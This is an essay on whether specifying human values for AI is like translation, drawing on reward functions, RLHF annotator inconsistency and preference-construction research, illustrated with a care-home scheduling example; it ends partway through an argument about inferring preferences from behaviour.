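# Where the analogy between value specification and natural-language translation breaks down

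## What it means to compare specifying values with translating

Value specification is the task of stating what people value in a form that can direct a machine's behaviour. The people whose values a specification is meant to describe are its stakeholders. Several writers on artificial intelligence have compared this task with translation. In their comparison, human values correspond to the original text, and a notation that a computer can act on corresponds to the foreign language. The comparison is attractive because translation is familiar, and its methods and the ways it goes wrong are known. At least one detailed proposal for building ethical machines relies on it.

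Suppose that a care home with thirty residents buys a program that decides each morning which carer goes to which resident, and when. The manager instructs it to "treat residents alike and respect their dignity". A program built on a large language model would accept that sentence as typed, but some part of it must still determine which rosters satisfy the instruction, whether engineers wrote that part by hand or training on people's ratings produced it.

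### From a value to a requirement

Engineers who design for moral values already call this work "translation". Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, defines specifying a value as translating it into more specific norms and design requirements. He takes a broad working definition of a value from the literature on human–computer interaction, where it means roughly whatever matters to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. He cautions that discrimination isn't valuable just because some people find it important to treat others differently by race or age, so designers should examine what stakeholders tell them before building it in. He also separates direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect ones, who are affected by it without interacting with it. In the care home, the manager and the carers would use the assistant but many residents never would, so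 the people whose dignity is at issue are mostly indirect stakeholders.

Someone has to decide what a value means before anyone can specify it. Van de Poel illustrates this with a health app, whose design depends on what privacy is taken to mean. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a time. If privacy is control, the app needs an interface where users can decide who sees what and change their minds. If privacy means that information flows according to the norms of its setting (a patient tells a doctor things that an employer should not know), the designers have to establish those norms first and then build them into the app.

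His tool for the next step is a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. For the care home, "dignity" might lead to the norm that residents choose when they get help with washing, and that norm might lead to the requirement that no roster may move an agreed washing time by more than twenty minutes. A designer can also start from a requirement and ask what norm or value it serves. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, applies such hierarchies to autonomous agents. It adds that stakeholders' goals and values change over time, so a system that once matched them may stop doing so.

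A requirement about washing times is still an English sentence. Software needs a formal language, such as a programming language or a system of logic, in which explicit rules fix the sentences and their meanings in advance. Current research puts several steps between prose and code. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, record values as goals and turn these into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Software can check these requirements for correct form and for conflicts with one another. Their case study is a network of medical sensors worn on the body. *HM-Req* (2026) stays closer to English. It offers a controlled natural language, a simplified English with a fixed grammar, for stating how machines that work around people should monitor them. Stakeholders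 then label the finished requirements with values from a standard psychological list, and the tool computes a score for how far those values conflict. The method of Silva Junior and colleagues is closer to translation because it derives the requirements from the values.

### Reward functions and Markov decision processes

Much of the theory of machine goals uses a different target from either of these, the reward function. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and the machine is built to maximise the long-run total of these numbers. The function is part of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty.

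A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In the care home, it would include the time, the residents still waiting and where each carer is. An action is a choice open to the machine in that state, such as sending a particular carer to room 4. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after an action. For example, helping someone wash may take fifteen minutes or forty, so the same assignment can lead to different next states. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is called the Markov property, after the mathematician Andrey Markov. A reward that also depends only on the present state and action is a Markov reward, and rewards of this kind cannot express some goals. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives a probability for each action.

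The machine does not chase the next reward alone. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time *t* onwards is the discounted sum of all later rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here *R* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount, is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each visit that starts on time earns a reward of 1. A roster with punctual visits at the first and third steps has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81, while one with punctual visits at the second and third steps has a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Both serve two residents on time, but the machine will rank the first higher.

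Apart from this preference for sooner over later, only the reward function in the model ranks one outcome above another. The states and transitions describe the building and the people in it, so the manager's instruction can affect the roster only through the reward. Engineers can write the reward by hand, or train a model to predict which outputs people rate more highly and use its predictions as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

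### Who has drawn the comparison, and why

Hibbard (2015) suggests in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that statistical learning may capture human values better than any list of rules that people write down. He bases this on the history of translation software. Programs that followed rules written by expert linguists did not translate accurately, because language has too many special cases, and programs that learned statistically from large samples of real usage did better. He regards the two tasks as related because people express their values in language. Later in the same chapter he makes a stronger claim, that trying to capture values with written rules is probably hopeless. Neural networks have since replaced the statistical programs he had in mind, but they also learn from examples, so that part of his argument has held up.

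His proposed design shows what he took the translation to be. A first system watches people for a long period without acting and builds a model of them and their surroundings. A second system, which does act, puts possible futures to the modelled people, asks each for a rating between 0 and 1, and in the simplest version averages the answers. It then chooses actions by an equation with the same skeleton as the return above:

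$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a} v(ha)$$

The value *v* of a history *h* is its utility *u* plus the discounted value of the best next action *a*. Unlike a Markov reward, the utility may depend on the past, because *h* covers everything the system has done and observed so far. For Hibbard, the original is human behaviour and judgement, and the translation is a number for every possible history. He reasons from language to values by analogy between two learning problems, and the analogy holds only as far as their data are alike. Translation programs learned largely from texts paired with human translations. In Hibbard's scheme, ratings given by simulated people take the place of those paired texts.

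Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment as Translation*, aimed instead to locate the central difficulty of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He imagined that computing power and data were free, so that software could hold a microscopically detailed model of the world and answer any question posed in the model's terms. It would still be hard to state what one wants. The model tracks molecules and fields, and nothing in it connects the sound of the word "cat" with the cells that make up a cat. Someone has to translate human concepts, the source in his version, into a low-level physical description, the target.

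Wentworth compared the options to ways of translating English into Korean. Programmers today translate by hand. Better programming languages would be like giving the translator a dictionary, though anyone able to compile it would already have solved most of the problem. Training a machine on examples resembles pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Korean speakers who don't know they are in a language lesson. Training it on rewards resembles paying them whenever they translate correctly, which requires a way to check their translations. The remaining option is to let the machine translate, which Wentworth expected to happen eventually. But a person must first convey the equivalent of "please learn this language" without the machine's help.

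A commenter objected that an AI system would probably have concepts at many levels, as people do, so the target need not be molecules. Wentworth replied that high-level concepts are an easier target only to the extent that the machine's resemble ours, and that there is no reason to expect a resemblance except where the structure of the world forces one. The objection looks stronger now that the leading systems learn from human writing and pick up human vocabulary. But a system that uses "dignity" fluently may still not draw the concept's boundaries where the residents would. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for an alignment newsletter, later debated with Wentworth whether trial and error could supply the missing check.

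The target may also be richer than the source. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation*, an online essay that builds on the same discussion, gives separate names to translation between human concepts and poorer ones and translation between human concepts and superhuman ones. A machine told to make diamonds has too poor a concept if its learned notion of a diamond includes cheap lookalikes. The essay predicted that progress in AI would fix most failures of that kind. It argued that translating into superhuman concepts would be much harder, and compared it to finding human equivalents for a rat's concepts. A commenter at the time doubted the essay's premise that every existing model still lagged behind people conceptually.

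In a two-way version of the comparison, neither side's starting model is a fixed original to which the other must be faithful. The two sides are agents, human or artificial, that have observed the same system differently and want different things from it. To agree on a plan for running it, they exchange symbols and revise their models until they share one that each accepts as a generalisation of its own, and each expects to gain from the plan. On this view, people will have more to learn from machines than machines from people, because machines will come to perceive much that people do not.

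LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that alignment takes more than translating our best ethical theories into a programming language. He compares the problem to hiring an estate agent, who knows things the homeowner does not and may want a quick sale when the homeowner wants a good price. Closing such gaps in knowledge and aims requires passing information, and he thinks only natural language is a rich enough channel when the gaps are complicated. If LaCroix is right, a one-off translation, however accurate, cannot replace continued conversation. His conclusion assumes that no other channel is as rich, which someone who hopes to learn values from observed behaviour would dispute.

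Each version of the analogy counts something different as a mistranslation. For Hibbard, it is a rating that misrepresents what people would say about a possible future. For Wentworth, it is a physical description that picks out something other than the oak trees its author had in mind. In the two-way version, it is a failure to arrive at a common model. An objection can therefore apply to one version but not another. For example, evidence that people had no settled view before anyone asked them would be a bigger problem for an account that starts from a fixed human original than for one in which both parties revise as they go.

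### What ordinary translation relies on

A translator who turns a signed Dutch contract into English has the whole contract in front of her. English can express the obligations in it, and a lawyer who reads both languages can confirm that the parties owe each other the same things in each version. Applied to value specification, these conditions become three questions. Do stakeholders have a finished source text, in the sense of values settled enough for a specification to be faithful to them? Can the target language, whether reward function, logic or code, express those values? Is there a bilingual checker who understands both well enough to judge whether the meaning survived?

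In the care home, the source text is the manager's sentence together with what the residents, their families and the carers value, because the sentence is meant to state those values. The target language is all the reward functions an engineer could define over the states and actions of the scheduling problem. In one candidate translation, the assistant earns 1 point at each step for every resident who is getting help at the time they chose. It loses 0.1 points for each minute of difference between the longest and shortest current waits, which is the engineer's rendering of "alike". It loses 5 points whenever it sends a carer to wash someone who has asked not to have that carer, which is part of the rendering of "dignity".

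The checker would need to know what the residents mean by these words and be able to work out which rosters score highest. She might be a senior nurse who has learned to read reward functions, or an engineer who has spent months on the corridors. She would compare the rule with the instruction and ask, for instance, whether equal waiting is what "alike" meant for a resident who needs two carers to get out of bed.

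## Evidence that people form their values while being asked about them

When a nurse asks a resident what "alike" means for someone who needs two carers, he may not yet have a view, because he may never have compared his wait with his neighbour's. His answer would then be new, and a specification that matched it would match a view her question had helped to produce. Psychologists call this preference construction, which means that a person forms a preference during elicitation (any procedure for getting people to state or reveal what they value) instead of recalling one. They test for it mainly by asking the same thing twice, in different ways or at different times, and comparing the answers.

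### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Researchers can find out which of two bets someone prefers by having her choose between them, or by asking for the lowest price at which she would sell each one, assuming she will want more for the bet she likes better. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, predicts that the two methods will agree because the same underlying values determine both answers. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) looked for pairs of bets on which the two methods would disagree.

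In one of their pairs, the safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar. The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2. Over many plays the two pay almost the same on average:

$$0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95 \qquad\qquad 0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$$

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose from twelve such pairs without playing any of the bets. The paper gives results for six pairs with no bets in common; results for the other six were almost the same. The students chose the safe bet about half the time. Roughly an hour later they priced each bet separately, and 127 of them asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They had reported equally strong preferences in the pairs they later reversed and in those they did not, so they had not been indifferent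 when they chose.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for everything else, usually by too little. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment, whereas the long shot has to come down from 16 dollars to about 4. The students' asking prices fit this account, averaging 7 cents below expected value for the safe bets and 3.56 dollars above it for the long shots. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs and buying prices instead of selling prices, the size of the possible loss affected only choices, and the size of the possible win affected only prices. Reversals were less common there, because people offer less when buying than they demand when selling.

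Carelessness would also produce mismatches, so the paper tests whether it could explain all of them. Its model assumes that each person has one true ranking of the two bets and sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. The best-fitting version predicts that people will choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher about as often as they choose the long shot but price the safe bet higher. The observed rates were 42.5% and 3.1% in the first experiment, 27.1% and 12.7% in the second, and 32.1% and 4.8% in a third designed to minimize carelessness. The 14 students in the third experiment played for money on a roulette wheel, answered every question three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Six of them still priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so on some pairs.

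The experimenters then interviewed eleven of the students and urged them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only when shown how the pattern could cost them money, and two refused. In a transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one student had chosen a near-certain 400 points over a long shot, an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600, all three times he was asked. Yet he had priced the safe bet at 400 and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein explained that he would buy the long shot from her for 550, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401, leaving him 149 points poorer and holding neither bet. He saw the problem at once but could not fix it. Lowering his price for the long shot to 399 felt false because he would not sell it for that, and he would not have been happier playing the long shot either. A specification of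 his values that matched his choice would contradict his prices.

The effect also occurs among people who aren't students. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas and found reversals for losing bets as well as winning ones. Developers who collect human feedback can use the same two methods, asking people either to choose between two outputs or to score each output separately.

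### Opinions that change between interviews

The bets at least held the students' attention, but people also answer survey questions that may never have interested them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions in several interviews. As Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position*, a paper on the human ratings used to train AI systems, the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers was quite low on several issues. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway, giving what researchers call non-attitudes. Later researchers attributed these answers to a wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant,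 and found that the distribution of answers shifts a good deal when a survey offers "don't know".

Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce unstable answers even from people with stable views. If he is right, better wording would reduce the instability. Repeating a question cannot show whether he is right, because people's answers waver both when the question is vague and when they have no opinion.

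In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 volunteers rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper form, some about general principles and some about issues then in the news. A hidden flap on the clipboard then replaced two of the statements with their opposites, so that the volunteers' ratings now endorsed views they had rejected. The experimenters asked them to read statements aloud and explain their ratings. Sixty-nine percent of the volunteers missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the position they had opposed minutes earlier.

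This experiment is the most direct evidence that people can produce reasons for a moral view on demand. It is weaker evidence that they didn't already have a view. Someone who sees her own handwriting beside a statement has good reason to trust that it records her answer, and may defend it for that reason while holding a different opinion. Even so, an engineer can't treat an articulate justification as proof of a settled value, because people in this experiment gave such justifications after the statements were altered with a glued-on piece of paper.

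### Prices that follow a random number

To specify someone's values, we need to know how much they value something as well as whether they value it. The best-known evidence that people form these amounts while being asked comes from shopping decisions. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment on 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each student looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and said whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. A random device selected which of the two answers would determine whether a sale took place, so either answer could cost them money.

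The digits carried no information about the products, but students with higher numbers offered more. Those in the top fifth by number offered an average of 56 dollars for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered 16. The students still ranked the goods consistently, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues explain how both could happen. Suppose a shopper would accept any price from 5 to 30 dollars for the ordinary wine and from 10 to 50 for the rare one. She is asked whether she would pay 25 dollars, the last two digits of her social security number, for the ordinary bottle, and she says yes for no strong reason. To be consistent with that answer, she must price the rare bottle above 25 dollars, and any later price she gives for either wine must also be above 25. Her later answers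 will then be consistent with one another, and an observer could fit an orderly demand curve to them, but the curve's overall height would still depend on her social security number.

Ignorance of the goods might explain this, so in a second experiment, 132 people at MIT first heard a sample of what they would be pricing, a harsh 30-second tone played through headphones. Some then considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, with tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, the first group demanded about 40 cents on average to listen, and the second about 60. According to the paper, the difference did not fade with further experience.

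Later tests found a weaker effect. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) moved the procedure from the classroom to a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. The correlation between a student's number and stated price had ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. Among 79 students stating selling prices in Los Angeles, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 and was statistically significant for only one of six goods. There was no significant effect on buying prices or on prices for simple lotteries. The goods differed slightly from the original ones, and the students were mostly undergraduates, so these differences could account for some of the gap.

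The results of another retest are disputed. The University of Nottingham, on behalf of the retest's co-author Fabio Tufano, describes them as evidence of a more modest effect, which would make it premature to radically revise economic models. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, replied that the same results were entirely consistent with the original. Pooled evidence favours a real but smaller effect. A meta-analysis of 53 studies of prices, in which Maniadis took part, found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports and weaker in laboratories. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results of all kinds, including estimates of fact, and found a large effect overall but a reduced or absent one when the anchor was a random number. It also found that real stakes weakened anchoring, whereas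 the meta-analysis of prices found that they made no discernible difference.

A social security number therefore has little effect on the prices most people give. But anchors that look relevant seem to have more effect, and an elicitation interview contains many of them. For example, when a manager asks residents whether twenty minutes is too long to wait, the number sounds like a carefully chosen standard.

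### Testing the ratings that train AI systems

In RLHF, people's ratings take the place of the source text, because the trained reward can be faithful only to those ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the signal when they disagree. Much recent work challenges the third assumption. Their paper addresses the first two, because they see little sense in combining preferences before checking that those preferences exist.

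They sort annotators' answers into four kinds. The last column shows how many of each kind they found among 44 contradictory pairs of ratings they examined closely.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Suggested handling | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task demands it | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question, interpret with caution | 14 |
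| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task or careless reading | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may not be fully formed | Use for training | 1 |

Their tests start from a simple model. Between two outputs, an annotator may prefer the first, prefer the second, or have no preference. The answer she gives depends on that and also on the conditions: the wording, the time, the order of presentation. A single answer cannot separate the two influences, so the researcher has to vary the conditions and hold the question fixed. For annotator *a*, consistency over time is the share of repeated items that get the same answer on both occasions:

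$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{rep}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\text{rep}}} \mathbf{1}\left[\, r_a(x, c_1) = r_a(x, c_2) \,\right]$$

Here *X*<sub>rep</sub> is the set of repeated items, *r* is the answer, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are two conditions that differ only in time. The bracket equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. With two options, guessing would produce a score near 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers within about 15 points of each other can count as a match. The same formula measures consistency when the wording or order changes, and a fourth test checks whether an annotator's answers correlate across different items about the same value.

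None of these tests can detect people who interpret the same question differently if each person is consistent. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Two carers who score rosters for "dignity" would pass every check if one always thought of privacy and the other of punctuality. Detecting these differences requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how groups respond to each item.

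Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests to two existing collections of ratings. One of them, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot replies in conversation. In 683 cases, one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these (about 20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median annotator's rate was higher, at 56%, which can happen when a few consistent annotators supply most of the cases. In the 44 of these 136 cases that appear in the table, the person had scored the same reply by the same model to the same prompt twice, and the two scores were 35 points apart on average.

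One annotator scored the same chatbot reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The reply had answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. The paper classes this as a non-attitude, because nothing in the exchange could justify such a range. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The paper calls this a constructed preference, since the reply could look balanced on one day and evasive on another. The only case it classes as a genuine preference concerned a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85.

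All 44 cases were selected because they contained contradictory ratings, so the table cannot give the share of non-attitudes in PRISM, and the selection guaranteed a low count of genuine preferences. The sorting also depended on the researchers' view of what an annotator could plausibly care about. They report that every contradiction over generic content was a non-attitude, but they had used generic content as one reason for applying that label. Some of the contradictions may come from how PRISM collected its scores. Participants scored replies from several models side by side, so the same greeting could get 100 beside poor alternatives and 50 beside better ones.

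In the second collection, PluriHarms, people score how harmful a prompt would be. It has no exact repeats, so the researchers tested rewording, using three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent and four in which one prompt was clearly worse. On the equivalent pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing its automatic shutdown. The first prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximising output, so a reader who knows nothing about reactors might take the second for an engineering question. If so, the annotator had a stable view of sabotage but did not recognise an instance of it.

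The results for the four unequal pairs are harder to use. The paper classes an annotator who scored the worse prompt 20 points higher as "marginally inconsistent", though that looks like the right answer. Its totals also conflict. It reports that 240 of all 673 pairs of scores were at least 15 points apart, but its breakdown puts 65% of the 392 pairs of scores for unequal prompts, or about 255, at 16 to 30 points apart. The figures for equivalent prompts are safer to cite because they do not depend on these results.

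### How removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings in PluriHarms skew towards "less harmful", so averaging doesn't cancel them out, which is a reason to identify them. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the rest, and the correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent annotators therefore pushes the verdicts towards "harmful", and it reversed the majority's classification for 18.6% of the prompts.

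This can easily happen on a small panel. Suppose three of seven people call a prompt harmful and four do not. If two of the four leave because their answers waver, the vote becomes three to two for "harmful", although nobody has changed their mind.

It is less clear which verdict is closer to what people value. The scale may cause part of the correlation, because people who score nearly everything close to 100 have much less room to contradict themselves than people who use the middle of the scale. A filter of this kind could therefore remove people for being moderate. The paper found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter would not obviously exclude one recognisable group. But leniency about harm is a value judgment, and the filter does select against it. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is an open question whether filtering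 yields a better reward model. For nearly a fifth of the prompts, someone therefore has to decide whose answers count before there is a majority view to translate.

### Moral choices repeated over two weeks

Most of PRISM's repeats concern small talk and everyday requests. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, presented in 2026 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied life-and-death choices. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years of life to be gained, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 choices per session. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not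 recognise them.

The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks. When a comparison was repeated, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They were less consistent when the features were evenly split, when they weighed more features at once, and when they took longer to decide.

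The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, but people changed in different ways. A group of 147 had steady answers and steady models, and relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. Another 55 gave unsteady answers while their weights hardly changed. The largest group, 153 people, kept changing both their answers and their weights. Models trained to predict individuals did worst on this last group. Under one common method, their error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest people, and in three of four tests their predictions got worse over time.

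Keswani and colleagues do not treat every change as a fault. Someone who stops considering a feature may have thought the matter through, or may be tired by the fortieth pair of patients. Only the first kind of change should alter the specification. Because choices look the same in both cases, the authors call for data on people's reasons, which interviews could provide.

### Practice, noise and stable judgments

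The best-known defence of stable preferences is the economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996. It holds that people have consistent preferences but often fail to act on them when a task is new. With practice, incentives and feedback, their answers settle on what they wanted all along. If so, experiments that test people only on their first attempt would measure confusion. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a similar defence, that an average person with enough experience will have fairly fixed preferences for common goods. They add that people are used to risky choices about money. They found no anchoring on lotteries, which is consistent with this defence.

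Other results are harder to reconcile with Plott's view. Casino patrons, who have plenty of practice with bets, also reversed their preferences. In 1979, Plott and David Grether tested preference reversals, hoping to show that they would disappear under an economist's controls, but the reversals persisted. The people who priced the harsh tone nine times did not converge on a common price. The kidney study partly supports him. Its steadiest participants grew more selective with practice, as people would if they were discovering what mattered to them, but the least steady kept shifting their weights to the end.

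Even where a person's prices become stable with practice, this would not settle the argument, because both accounts predict it. In Ariely's account, a shopper's prices become stable because she remembers an arbitrary first answer and stays consistent with it. Plott would expect the same stability but explain it as the shopper discovering what she values. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to start people from different first answers and see whether their prices converge with practice, as the experiment with the tone attempted to do.

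Plott's mechanism also needs feedback. Someone who pays 56 dollars for a keyboard will learn whether it was worth the money, but someone who allocates a kidney to the younger of two imaginary patients gets no such feedback. The care home falls between these cases. Residents live with a roster every day and can soon tell whether they mind a late wash, but they may never see how the same rule treats a resident on another floor. Plott's hypothesis is therefore most credible for values whose consequences people experience themselves.

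A different defence accepts that answers vary and treats the variation as information. In a random-utility model, each option has a fixed value to a person, and chance disturbs each choice. A common form gives the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

where *u* is the value of each option to her. A difference of 1.1 means that she picks A about 75% of the time, and a difference of 0.2 means about 55%. Inconsistency then indicates how nearly matched the options are. The model predicts one of the main findings of the kidney study, that people waver most over the hardest comparisons, without supposing that anyone lacks a stable preference. It also suits RLHF, since many reward models have this form already.

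Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference. Someone who favours A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and training on that can be defensible. But they object that different causes can produce the same 75%. If an annotator always picks whichever reply appears first, and reply A appears first three times in four, the model would record a moderate preference for A where none exists. Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals raise a related difficulty, because random noise around a single set of values should not lead people to favour the safe bet when choosing and the long shot when pricing. A richer model could include a term for each method of asking, but it would still not show which method reveals the person's values.

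Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the annotators' contradictions, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and type of content. They also say that many judgments are sound. They think people probably hold stable preferences when one output is clearly better than another, as in many RLHF tasks. They worry about the growing use of the method on contested matters, such as political neutrality or emotional support.

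### Which values the evidence covers

In most of these experiments, people had to give amounts or make fine judgments, such as pricing a bet, scoring harm out of 100, or weighing the merits of two strangers who differ in eight respects. People were much better at putting things in order, as with the keyboard and the trackball, and at choosing when nearly every consideration pointed the same way. Strong attachments also lasted better. Converse found that Americans' loyalty to a political party was far more stable than their views on government policy.

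Nobody in these studies was deciding how other people would wash, dress or feed them for years to come. Participants in the kidney study were members of the public, not patients or surgeons, and two weeks is too short to show whether a conviction changes or lasts. The experiments hardly test the kind of value held by a resident who has refused all her life to undress in front of strangers. They provide no evidence that rewording the question would change her answer, and a specification that ignored this value would be unfaithful to something she held before anyone asked.

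However, the engineer needs more than that refusal. The candidate reward function for the care home deducts 5 points for sending an unwanted carer and 0.1 for each minute of difference between the longest and shortest waits, so one unwanted carer is as bad as a 50-minute gap. Residents might agree at once on which they mind more but have no exchange rate to report. If the engineer asks them whether 50 minutes sounds about right, she gives them an anchor for their answer.

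## Whether stating a value reports it or completes it

Suppose two residents of the care home have lost their speech after strokes. Each had earlier asked not to be washed by a certain carer. The engineer asks their families what should happen if a resident wakes in a soiled bed when the carer she refused is free and nobody else will be for forty minutes. One family thinks leaving her there would offend her dignity. The other thinks letting that carer undress her would be worse. Neither family had considered the case before, and the manager wants one rule for both women.

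The candidate reward function already contains a rule. It deducts 5 points for an unwanted carer and 4 for a forty-minute gap in waits, so on these penalties alone the program will make her wait. Whether that mistranslates "dignity" depends on what the value was like before the engineer asked. It may have been complete, with an answer the families had not yet found (the discovery view). It may have been partly formed, so that putting it into words changes it (the articulation view). Or it may have left this case open, so that no answer exists until somebody decides (the decision view).

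### Values as facts still to be found

The philosopher Peter Railton gave the discovery view a well-known form in the 1980s. He held that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her to want in her actual position. His example is a dehydrated traveller who longs for a glass of milk. An idealised version of the traveller, with full knowledge of his condition, would want him to want clear liquids instead.

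A resident's adviser would know what it is like for her to lie in a soiled bed for forty minutes, or to be washed by that carer. If the adviser would reject the reward function's verdict, the reward function is in error, even if everyone in the building had approved it. The two women's advisers might also disagree with each other. Each family would then be right about its own relative, and the manager would be mistaken in wanting a single rule.

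Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole in the early 2000s. He suggested that a machine should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people we want to be. The definition counts only wishes that the extrapolated people would share. If the two families would still disagree after learning everything relevant, there is no such wish about the soiled bed. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) objects that nobody knows how a machine would carry out the extrapolation. It also objects that the approach treats people as black boxes, because the machine must simulate their wishes from the outside when it could ask them.

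*What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay, describes the engineering counterpart. A machine would learn a utility function that captures what people care about by observing their behaviour, and would then pursue it more capably than people can. To examine whether this is possible even in principle, the essay assumes that the machine has unlimited computing power and data. The machine can put a person in any simulated situation, with false memories of how she got there, and watch what she does.

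A commenter pointed out that someone with different memories may be a different person with different values. The essay's author suggested starting from the person as she is today and adding new experiences without removing old ones, but conceded that this starting point might still not determine her values. She may adopt different life goals depending on which of two convincing moral arguments she hears. This is also a difficulty for Railton, because a resident might then have several fully informed advisers, each of whom learned things in a different order.

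The author also offered a way to keep the idea of a true utility function for people whose choices are inconsistent, which is to rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a function that makes it optimal. Another commenter replied that "best" is as obscure as "true". Anyone doing the ranking would face hard judgment calls and worry about making mistakes by a standard she could not describe.

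### Why behaviour cannot separate aims from methods

Even if each person has a complete set of values, a machine must still work out what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching behaviour is not enough, however much of it the machine sees. They describe a person by two things, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns her aims into actions, including all her skill, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy π:

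$$p(R) = \pi$$

The machine is given π exactly, but to recover *R* it must work out two unknown quantities from that one known quantity.

In the simplest case, a carer chooses one of three rooms to visit, and *R* gives how much each visit is worth to her.

| Room | *R* | −*R* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | −3 |
| 9 | 1 | −1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

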